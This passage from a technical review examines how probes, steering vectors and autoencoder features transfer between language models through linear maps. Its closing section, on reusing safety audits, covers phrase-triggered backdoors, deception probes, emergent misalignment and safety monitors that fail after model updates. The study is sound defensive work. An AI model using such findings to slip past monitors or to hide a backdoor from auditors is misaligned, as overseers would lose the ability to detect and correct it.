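### Fitting the map

The softmax theorem shows that $A$ exists but doesn't give its entries. If two models use the same tokens and make identical predictions, we can compute $A$ from the unembeddings of $d$ suitable tokens, using the formula in the proof. For hidden layers or models with different tokens, researchers have to estimate a map by running the same inputs through both models.

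If the relation is exact, $d$ paired inputs with linearly independent embeddings determine $A$. If the map also includes a constant offset, we need one more pair. Fewer pairs leave part of $A$ undetermined. In the worked example, the matrix with 1 and −1 on its diagonal maps P's target embedding to its source embedding, but maps Q's to $(3,5)$ instead of $(1,-1)$.

Researchers have to test the linear map on new inputs, because a perfect fit on $d$ inputs is not evidence of equivalence. For the same reason, CCA can't distinguish layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

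Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between middle layers of three language models from different families. They used ridge regression, which limits the size of the map's entries, on 12,800 ordinary texts. That is about three texts per dimension for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new texts of the same kind, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that they used to test the transfer. These layers are far from linearly equivalent, and a map that fits ordinary text can miss differences that matter for a particular concept.

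They also fitted a separate map in each direction, because models of different widths have no invertible map between them. Even when the widths are equal, the two fitted maps aren't inverses if the fit is imperfect. For example, if two one-dimensional representations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, regression gives a slope of 0.8 in both directions, but the inverse of either map would have a slope of 1.25.

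### When the map is ill-conditioned

A matrix is *ill-conditioned* if it stretches some directions far more than others. Its *condition number* is the largest stretching factor divided by the smallest. The relative error of a transferred direction can be roughly as large as the condition number times the relative error of the map.

Suppose $A$ is the stretching matrix from the earlier example, which has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and therefore a condition number of 100. The steering direction $(0,1)$ should become $(0,10)$. If we estimate the small entry as 0.15, it becomes about $(0,6.7)$ instead and has only two thirds of the intended effect. If we estimate that entry as −0.05, the transferred direction steers the wrong way. An error of 0.05 in the large entry would change a steering direction by only about 0.5%.

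Probes are less exposed to this problem. If the fitted map predicts each source embedding to within 0.05, a probe of length 1 gives scores within 0.05 of the correct ones, whatever the condition number. In the example, the map would be this accurate if the second coordinate of the target embeddings always lay between −1 and 1. Steering has to move that coordinate by 10, far beyond the range of the data, so a small error in the map has a large effect. This could be one reason steering directions lost more of their effect than probes in most of Sadeghi and Becker's transfers, although their models don't meet the theorem's conditions.

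### Linear properties hold in all equivalent models or in none

A linear property is a regularity within one model's representations, such as parallel differences between pairs of words. Marconato and colleagues study when a linear property found in one model must also hold in every model that makes the same predictions. Their main result concerns *relational linearity*.

Take a text $s$ and a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents this question linearly if a single matrix $B$ and vector $c$ satisfy

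$$f(s\,q) = B f(s) + c$$

for every text $s$, where $s\,q$ is the text followed by the question. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are then a linear function of $f(s)$ plus a constant. A linear probe can therefore read the model's answer from the text's embedding before anyone asks the question. It recovers the answer that the model would give, whether or not that answer is right.

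Under exact linear equivalence, the proof takes one line. Substituting $Af'$ for $f$ and multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives

$$f'(s\,q) = (A^{-1}BA)\,f'(s) + A^{-1}c.$$

The target therefore has the property too, with the matrix $A^{-1}BA$. The same argument works in the other direction, so either both models have the property or neither does.

The full theorem also covers models of different widths and models without diversity. It requires the equation to hold only in a chosen subspace of the unembedding differences, such as the one spanned by the possible answers. This subspace must lie within $\mathcal{N}$, the part of the unembedding space that affects predictions, and the part of $f(s)$ that $B$ uses must lie within $\mathcal{M}$, the part of the embedding space that affects predictions. Both conditions always hold under diversity.

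If the second condition fails, an equivalent model can lose the property. For example, suppose the second coordinate of a model's embedding doesn't directly affect any prediction, but $B$ uses it to determine whether the text is in English. An equivalent model could distort that coordinate nonlinearly, and then there might be no matrix that recovers the answer from the text's embedding.

Under the theorem, either all models with exactly the same predictions represent a question linearly or none do, so researchers have to establish by experiment that at least one does. Even then, finding a linear property in GPT-2 doesn't show whether a model with different predictions has it. Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear properties emerge, "if they do at all".

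### Steering vectors that differ but act alike

In the exact last-layer case, only one steering direction has a given effect on all the log-odds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that at middle layers, more than one direction can have the same effect.

For a small steering strength $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$. The *Jacobian* matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ gives a vector with the same effect to this approximation, so infinitely many vectors steer the model in approximately the same way.

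They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed the mean difference $v$ from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random vectors at right angles to $v$, steered the middle layer with the result, and scored the generated texts with automatic classifiers.

The scores hardly changed. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. They also compared $v$ with the leading principal component of the same activations. Its cosine similarity with $v$ ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

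Similar scores for two steering vectors are informative only if each vector has a large effect on its own. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had almost the same score despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. They might change sentiment by similar amounts through different directions, but their scores would also be similar if neither had much effect.

The logits, unlike the classifiers, show that adding a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ affects the output. This vector moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as $v$ did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far.

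Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that these changes were 27% to 53% smaller than those from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. But replacing $v$ also removes its effect, so even if all directions affected the logits equally, adding a vector would cause a change about 29% smaller than replacing one. This is close to the result for Qwen. The experiments therefore show that many vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that they have the same effect on the output.

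The argument also needs a $v_0$ that has no effect for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't compute the Jacobian. They inferred that such directions are common from the activations for 200 prompts, which varied mainly along 57 to 139 directions out of thousands. But the activations for 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions in any model, and steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary can still affect the output. They acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between how much activations vary along a direction and its effect on the output. In a further test with different kinds of prompt, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

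If their conclusion is even approximately right, researchers can't judge whether two models encode a trait the same way by checking whether $A^{-1}$ maps one model's steering vector onto the other's. Vectors from different prompts or extraction methods could fail this check even in equivalent models. A better test is to transfer the vector and measure its effects in the target model, including effects on outputs unrelated to the trait.

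## How well do probes, steering directions and features transfer in practice?

The exact transfer rules apply to the last layers of models that make identical predictions. Most experiments transfer directions between middle layers, where no exact theorem applies, and sometimes the models have different training data and tokenisers. If a transferred direction works in the target model, the two models must share some structure. This doesn't show that the theorem explains that structure, because rival explanations, such as common patterns in the training text, predict it too.

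### What a transfer experiment has to rule out

A linear map from the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B to the 3,584 of Gemma-2-9B has about 8.3 million adjustable entries. Researchers therefore have to check that a successful transfer comes from similarity between the models rather than the map's flexibility.

A map can send unrelated directions in the source model to similar directions in the target model. Sadeghi and Becker checked for this by shuffling the concept labels in the source model before computing the mean difference, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. In one of their transfers, 5% of these meaningless directions had a cosine similarity above 0.66 with the target's own mean difference. A high cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a concept's direction has transferred, unless it is compared with the similarities from shuffled labels.

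| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A probe or steering direction computed in the target itself | How large an effect to expect |
| A random direction with the same side effects | Whether any push would change the behaviour |
| A map fitted on mismatched pairs | Whether the map's flexibility is enough |
| Shuffled concept labels in the source | Whether the map makes unrelated directions look alike |
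| Simple word vectors in place of the source model | Whether word statistics are enough |

None of the studies below uses all five.

### Transfer between three model families

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text, so the maps contained no information about either concept.

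The probes had to distinguish true from false answers to questions, or positive from negative reviews. Sadeghi and Becker measured the probes' performance with the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For steering, they added the mean difference and measured how much this favoured the correct answer over the best wrong one, or positive words over negative ones. They compared steering directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same KL divergence.

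The table gives each transferred direction's performance as a share of that of the target's own direction. For probes, performance is AUC minus 0.5.

| Transfer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
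| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept more than steering directions did in 11 of the 12 transfers. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By these criteria, however, nine transfers were inconclusive, two showed strong sharing for both probing and steering, and one showed it for probing only. All 12 results also come from the same three models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

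AUC overstates how well the probes transfer. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the transferred probe has 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 87% of the AUC above chance (0.40/0.46). But if the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the transferred probe's class means are only 73% as far apart as those of the target's own probe. Measured by this distance, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 transfers.

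The steering result also depends on the choice of direction. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison with directions between the best probe and the mean difference. Three of the six truthfulness transfers had nearly the same effect as the target's own direction of the same kind, and the other three had 40% to 50% of that effect.

Their third concept was whether a model can answer a factual question. Steering towards "unknown" makes a model answer "I don't know" more often. Transferred probes for this concept kept 89% to 96% of their performance. Transferred steering directions kept 30% to 79% of their effect on questions to which the model had given varying wrong answers.

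Sadeghi and Becker also steered with random directions here, a control they did not run for truthfulness or sentiment. Some of the transfers look weaker by comparison. The direction from Llama raised the share of "I don't know" answers in Qwen by 12 percentage points, but a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 9. The direction from Gemma raised it by 24.

The experiments support using different rules to transfer probes and steering directions. Steering directions worked better under the steering rule than under the probe rule in all 12 transfers for truthfulness and sentiment, and probes worked better under the probe rule. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule performed close to chance.

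A transferred direction can also steer the target model without resembling that model's own direction. The two sentiment directions transferred to Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, but they had about 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's mean difference was a poor probe for sentiment, so Sadeghi and Becker think most of its length lies in directions unrelated to sentiment.

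The probes transferred well even though the maps fitted the concept texts poorly, because a probe only requires the map to be accurate along one direction. Successful probe transfer therefore doesn't show that the models are close to linearly equivalent. The poor fit may explain some of the loss in steering.

### Stitching together models of different sizes

Models from one family are an easier case, because they share a tokeniser and usually their training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a smaller model $A$ with a larger model $B$ from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained two affine maps together, $T_\uparrow$ from $A$ to $B$ and $T_\downarrow$ from $B$ to $A$. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations for the same token, training minimises the average over tokens of

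$$\|T_\uparrow h_A-h_B\|^2+\|T_\downarrow h_B-h_A\|^2+\|T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h_A-h_A\|^2+\|T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h_B-h_B\|^2,$$

with each term divided by its number of dimensions. The first two terms make the maps accurate, and the last two make them as close to inverses as the different widths allow.

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran a text through the first layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model, and finished the computation there. Starting in the smaller GPT-2 model and finishing in the larger one gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the smaller model alone. The same test on Gemma gave 3.28, which is worse than the small model's 2.52 or the large model's 2.36. This test is stricter than moving a single probe, since errors in any direction the later layers use can affect the predictions.

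To transfer a sparse autoencoder, Chen and colleagues map the larger model's activation down, apply the small model's autoencoder, and map the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a single autoencoder for the larger model. The transferred autoencoder left 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 21% for the original in Gemma-2-2B. The unexplained share rose from 17% to 52% in the Pythia pair and from 11% to 39% in the GPT-2 pair. Some of the loss occurs because the transferred autoencoder's feature directions span no more dimensions than the small model has.

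The transferred autoencoder is still a useful starting point for training. In Pythia, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation, including that used for the maps, than an autoencoder trained from scratch.

Structural features transferred fairly consistently between the two GPT-2 models, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Two models can therefore represent much of the same grammar but differ in some of the topics they represent. To separate the two kinds of feature, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They classified a feature as structural if it was active in every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and as semantic otherwise. They then measured transfer by correlating each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction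 in one model with its estimated contribution in the other.

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification tasks using the two Pythia models. A probe trained on the small model's activations was about as accurate on the large model's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on the large model. Probes they built from a few autoencoder features usually did better than probes built from random features, but did poorly on programming languages and human languages until they were retrained on the large model. Because retraining uses labels from the large model, its success shows that the transferred features contain the relevant information, but doesn't show that the original probe transfers.

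### Why steering works for some languages

Chen and colleagues next tried to make the Gemma models reply in 20 other European languages. They computed the mean difference between text in the target language and English text, then transferred it from the 2B model to the 9B model and from the 9B to the 2B. The table shows the share of replies to 163 English prompts that were in the target language. Without steering, that share was never more than 1%.

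| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Romanian | 40% | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The experiment did not include a random direction for comparison, but one would be very unlikely to produce German replies 83% of the time. The successes are therefore good evidence that the two models represent some languages in related ways.

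The failures are harder to interpret, because the models might share structure that the maps miss. Languages that are more common in web text transferred better. The maps were trained on OpenWebText, which may have contained too little Czech or Greek for the maps to learn the relevant directions. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their weaker results on other instructions, where the steering directions depended on chat-formatting tokens that were absent from the maps' training data.

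A direction taken from another model can steer a model better than its own direction does. The 9B model's own direction produced French in only 9% of replies, while the direction from the smaller model produced it in 69%. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese followed the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues summarise each transfer by dividing its success rate by that of the target model's own direction and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. French therefore scores 1, and so does Romanian in the 9B model, where the transferred direction produced one Romanian reply and the model's own direction produced none. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, but a score near 1 doesn't always mean the transfer worked.

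### Studies with weaker controls

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that an affine map relates any two models with the same tokeniser and training data. They tested this by transferring steering directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. On various multiple-choice tasks, they steered the larger model separately with its own direction and with the transferred one, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated across questions.

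This correlation could be high even if neither direction had any effect. The same model answers the same questions in both cases, so its unsteered preferences alone would make the results correlate. A better test would subtract those preferences and include a random direction as a control.

Bello and colleagues also compared the feature vectors of sparse autoencoders trained on the two models. They used linear regression to predict the 16,384 vectors of the smaller model from those of the larger one, and took an error of about 114 as strong evidence of a linear relation. However, if every vector has length 1, as is common, unrelated vectors would give almost the same error. A regression on 3,584 unrelated variables explains about 3,584/16,384 of the total squared length by chance, which leaves an error of

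$$\sqrt{16{,}384-3{,}584}\approx 113.$$

The random matrices used for comparison had much larger errors, but this may be only because their entries were larger. The autoencoders were also trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the vectors to be in the same order. Bello and colleagues mention that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

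*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map on the two models' unembeddings, so it doesn't need paired texts. This works when the models share tokens, because each shared token supplies a pair. Steering directions from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 mostly had similar effects in the 8B version, and directions also transferred between GPT-2 models.

A map between two models' unembeddings is the right kind of map for transferring probes, but steering directions generally need a different one. The two maps are the same, up to scale, if the models' representations differ only by a rotation and scaling. The successful transfers may therefore mean that the relation between these models is close to a rotation, apart from scale, although the softmax theorem doesn't cover models that make different predictions.

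### Is a rotation enough?

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this more directly. They assigned each word the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. If $J$ is the average Jacobian of the final layer's activations with respect to that layer, and $u_t$ is the unembedding of word $t$, this direction is

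$$v_t = J^\top u_t .$$

Researchers fitted a rotation to map the directions of 6,000 words in one language model onto their directions in another, then used it to transfer the directions of 300 other words. They made 56 such transfers among 17 models from five families.

They judged the result by its side effects on other words. For example, steering a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They steered the target model with its own direction and with the transferred one, and compared how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. The table gives the rank correlations between the two sets of changes.

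| How the direction was transferred | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between unembeddings | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The shuffled control shows that the map's flexibility does not explain the agreement. The unembeddings alone account for much of the agreement, so only part of it depends on the layers in between.

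A rotation did about 92% as well as the best linear map. Also matching the variances of the two sets of directions raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, so most of the remaining difference came from scale. The comparison may somewhat favour the rotation, because the linear map might improve further with more than 6,000 words, which is only about 1.5 per dimension for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

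As with neighbour overlap, the models are more alike than identical predictions would require. The normalisation steps in transformers fix the angles within each model, but they don't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. When Murphy and Brostow replaced this normalisation in a small image classifier, a rotation still did as well as before, relative to the best linear map. They suggest that models learn the same relations between concepts because the models describe the same world, and they leave testing this to future work.

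The match is also approximate. If the two sets of directions differed only by a rotation and a change of scale, steering each model with its own direction would produce nearly the same pattern of side effects in both. The actual patterns correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45.

### Transfer between language and vision models

Murphy and Brostow then studied 19 image classifiers that had been trained, without any text, to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. They fitted rotations between the directions for class names in the language models and the directions for the same classes in the classifiers, then tested the rotations on 120 other classes.

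Directions transferred to some extent both ways between the classifier and the language model in all 437 pairs, while rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. But the transferred directions had only 23% of the effect of the target model's own directions in classifiers and 20% in language models. In classifiers, closely related classes also received about two thirds of the effect, so the transferred directions mostly conveyed the general kind of object. The intended class gained more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

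Transfer worked much better into Qwen3-VL, a model trained on both images and text. Adding a transferred "elephant" direction and subtracting the "dog" direction could make the model call a dog an elephant. This kind of change succeeded in 87% of tests, or 74% when the researchers limited the map to 300 dimensions. The same method succeeded in 51% with GloVe vectors, which have 300 dimensions and are built from counts of which words occur together. Word statistics alone are therefore enough for much of this transfer, as the explanation based on patterns in the training data would predict.

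Vision models trained without class labels or captions did not show this kind of agreement, even after the researchers added a classifier. Their activations still resembled those of language models, so shared labels may matter for how directions affect the output. This would fit the softmax theorem, which also relies on shared labels. However, an image classifier and a language model share only the names of some classes, and their predictions are far from identical.

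## Can a safety audit of one model be carried over to another?

Auditing every new model from scratch is expensive, so auditors would like to reuse results from a model they have already examined. Whether this works depends on what the audit produced, which may be a *detector*, such as a probe for deception, an *intervention*, such as a steering direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or a *verdict*, such as "we found no harmful mechanism".

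| Product | What has to match in the second model |
|---|---|
| Detector | The direction that the probe reads, on harmful as well as harmless inputs, and the threshold for raising an alarm |
| Intervention | The steering direction, and the way later layers respond to the changed activations |
| Verdict | Every mechanism that could cause the harm, on every input the verdict covers |

### Audits look where equivalence is untested

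Auditors search for rare behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well unless a prompt contains a secret phrase, which occurs in one in a million ordinary prompts. A second model without this backdoor could make identical predictions on all other prompts, so the average KL divergence between the models would be tiny. A set of 12,800 ordinary texts, the number that Sadeghi and Becker used to fit their maps, would have about a 1.3% chance of containing the phrase. A map between the two models could therefore fit all of those texts perfectly and still be wrong on prompts that trigger the backdoor.

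The problem doesn't require a deliberate backdoor, since even retrained copies of one model can behave differently on unusual inputs.

Equivalent models make the same predictions, so two models that differ in safety can't be equivalent on the inputs that matter. An auditor who assumes the two models are equivalent in order to show that the second is safe has therefore assumed the conclusion.

A probe can still detect a harmful request in both models even if one refuses it and the other complies. The probe only needs both models to represent the request as harmful.

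### Detectors in updated versions of one model

A safety audit is easiest to carry over from a model to its fine-tuned successor, which starts from the same weights and has the same layers. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests a model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of both models.

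Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, did little damage. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests for each kind of quantisation, compared with 43% to 54% for each kind of fine-tuning. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, their AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the updated models had usually kept the information. Duan therefore fitted a linear map from the updated activations back to the original ones, using unlabelled prompts that both versions had processed. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, whereas maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse. A repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. But the repaired probes for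 personal information reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, about the same as the original 0.855.

Sometimes a probe can be moved to another model without a map between the two models' representations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to their chat versions and to versions fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. These updates rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the base models, changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests also contain alarming words. Duan's refusal probes also rarely failed on XSTest, so the two studies agree on this kind of prompt.

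Such rotations do little harm because a probe still measures part of the difference between safe and unsafe prompts after the direction separating them has rotated. If the two sets of prompts form round clouds of equal size, a 30° rotation leaves the probe with $\cos 30^\circ$, or 87%, of the original separation.

### A stable ranking with the wrong threshold

A detector also needs a threshold, which AUC doesn't evaluate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 tests.

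The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, which compared two successive versions of a Mistral chat model, the false-alarm rate fell by more than half, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

This is possible because AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score preserves the ranking but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%.

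Resetting the probe's threshold is a simple remedy for false alarms. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests of their first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate on other prompts to within 4% of its target. Mapping the activations back with ridge regression and keeping the old threshold worked less well. In all 27 tests, the false-alarm rate differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5. Duan's kind of repair can therefore restore a probe's ranking but leave it with the wrong threshold.

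Harmless prompts can't show how many harmful ones the detector now misses. To measure that, auditors need labelled harmful prompts.

### Detectors in unrelated models

To carry a probe over to a model from another family, auditors need a map between the two models' representations. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes from four families and finds cosine similarities below 0.02 in absolute value, which is about the size typical of unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. This rules out copying a probe's weights, but it doesn't show that the models lack shared structure, because a rotation between their representations could produce the same similarities. The paper also reports that probes trained on two chat models' responses reached an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.72 on the corresponding base models, so a probe may not transfer well even between a chat model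 and its own base model.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted flexible maps in both directions between seven models from three families. They used the maps to apply one model's probe for hallucinated answers to another model's activations. The average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the models' relative sizes. If the scores for correct and hallucinated answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.69 that wrongly flagged 1% of correct answers would catch only about 5% of hallucinations. Part of this weakness may come from the difficulty of the task, so the fair comparison is between the transferred probe and one trained on the second model's own activations.

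A shared base model also matters for detecting backdoors. Tsatsos cites 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found directions that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. These directions generalised between models with different hidden goals if the models shared a base model, but not between models built on different ones.

### Errors that depend on the type of input

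A detector can fail on a new kind of input even if the model stays the same. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie detectors on three large language models. The average AUC was 0.99 on the type of lie used in training but 0.67 on other types.

One reason is that probes can learn the wrong property. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines a dataset whose prompts tell a model to deceive. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly anyway. The probe scored these examples the same as successful lies, so it was detecting the instruction to deceive. Similarly, *Rift* (2026) reports a lie detector that transferred perfectly between subjects such as geography and science, but all the lies came from one role-play template that wasn't used for the honest answers. Such a detector could transfer to a second model with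 an excellent AUC and still miss lies that the model tells without being instructed to.

Tsatsos found a comparable weakness in probes for harmful requests. In the base models, the probes at their default threshold wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of everyday requests. In the versions trained to reason, they wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of the dangerous-sounding prompts. For the base models, the average error rate over all harmless prompts would therefore depend mainly on how many of them sound dangerous.

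How well a probe generalises from one type of input to another can differ between models. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes generalise much better between sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other kinds of untruthfulness in base models than in chat models. A transferred probe's success on factual errors would therefore be weak evidence that it also detects sycophancy.

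### Interventions on harmful behaviour

An intervention has to change what the second model does, so whether it transfers also depends on that model's later layers. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call software tools and sometimes propose harmful calls, such as rejecting job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They estimated a direction associated with such calls in a small model and mapped it into a larger one from the same family. They derived the map from harmless requests alone.

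Subtracting the mapped direction reduced the share of responses with a harmful tool call by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 8 points in Ministral-3-14B. Random directions changed this share by at most 1.6 points, so a generic disturbance can't explain the larger reduction. Accuracy on legitimate tool use fell by less than 3 points in every experiment.

The size of the effect is less certain, because other language models judged which calls were harmful. In a separate check on Llama, the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. Bonás and colleagues also had to observe the larger model to choose the strength of the intervention. They couldn't do this for Qwen3.5-27B, because none of its 340 development responses contained a relevant call. A transferred intervention is harder to test when the behaviour it targets is rare.

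Sudakov and colleagues also transferred interventions on refusal, and their flexible maps preserved more of the effect than simpler maps did.

The evidence is more mixed for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Earlier work found similar directions in models fine-tuned on different data, and removing one such direction cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all these models were light fine-tunes of a single checkpoint, so the evidence concerns similar changes to a common starting point.

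Safety findings don't always carry over, even between models fine-tuned from the same base. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that three fine-tunes of one Qwen model share three of their five most important attention heads, but one fine-tune's activations from these heads could only partly replace another's. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a medical-advice model's misalignment direction reduced its misbehaviour, but removing the same direction from an insecure-code model with the same base made that model misbehave more.

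*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extends the test to four model families. Mapped directions reduced the spread of code-related misbehaviour by 13 to 46 points, but random and perpendicular directions of the same strength did about as well. The reduction is therefore poor evidence that the families share a misalignment direction.

### Why a verdict transfers less well

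Auditors can test a detector carried over from one model to another on labelled examples and count its errors. When an audit finds nothing harmful, they have no such examples to check that result against, so they can't tell that it is wrong until the harm occurs.

Transferring a verdict also requires a much closer match between the models than transferring probes does. Suppose the first model has one internal variable $s$, and the second has $s$ and another variable $t$, which is 0 unless a prompt contains a secret phrase. On ordinary prompts, the map that keeps $s$ and drops $t$ fits perfectly. Every probe transferred through this map reads only $s$. The probes could work as well as they did on the first model, but they would not reveal the mechanism that uses $t$, however many were transferred.

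An audit's verdict can mean two things, and identifiability theory offers little help in carrying either over to another model. If the verdict means that the first model doesn't *behave* harmfully, it also holds for a second model with identical predictions, whatever the representations. But to establish that the predictions match on the audit's prompts, auditors have to run those prompts through the second model, which repeats the behavioural part of the audit.

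If the audit's verdict means that the model contains no harmful *mechanism*, identical predictions on the audit's prompts aren't enough to carry the verdict over to another model. Even Grillo and Montúfar's theorem requires equal outputs on every possible input, which an audit can't establish by testing.

If a model gives no harmful response to 3,000 prompts chosen at random from one source, auditors can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful responses to prompts from that source is below about 0.1%. They can't use this result to limit the rate for another model without a further assumption.

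A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating which model versions a case covers and which changes require a new assessment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a separate kind of claim for updates, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Supporting this claim requires evidence about both versions.

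*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that auditors can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures, but that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence after a material change.

Outsiders may not know whether such a change has occurred. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines nine providers and finds none with a complete, verifiable link between the model it serves and the version in its published safety evaluation.

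### A procedure for reusing an audit

The evidence supports reusing detectors and interventions under the following conditions.

1. **Fit the map on paired inputs.** Auditors should record the exact version of each model, run the same inputs through both, and test the map on inputs they didn't use to fit it. These should include texts like those in the audit, since a map can fit neutral text well and safety-related text badly. Probes and steering directions need their separate transfer rules.
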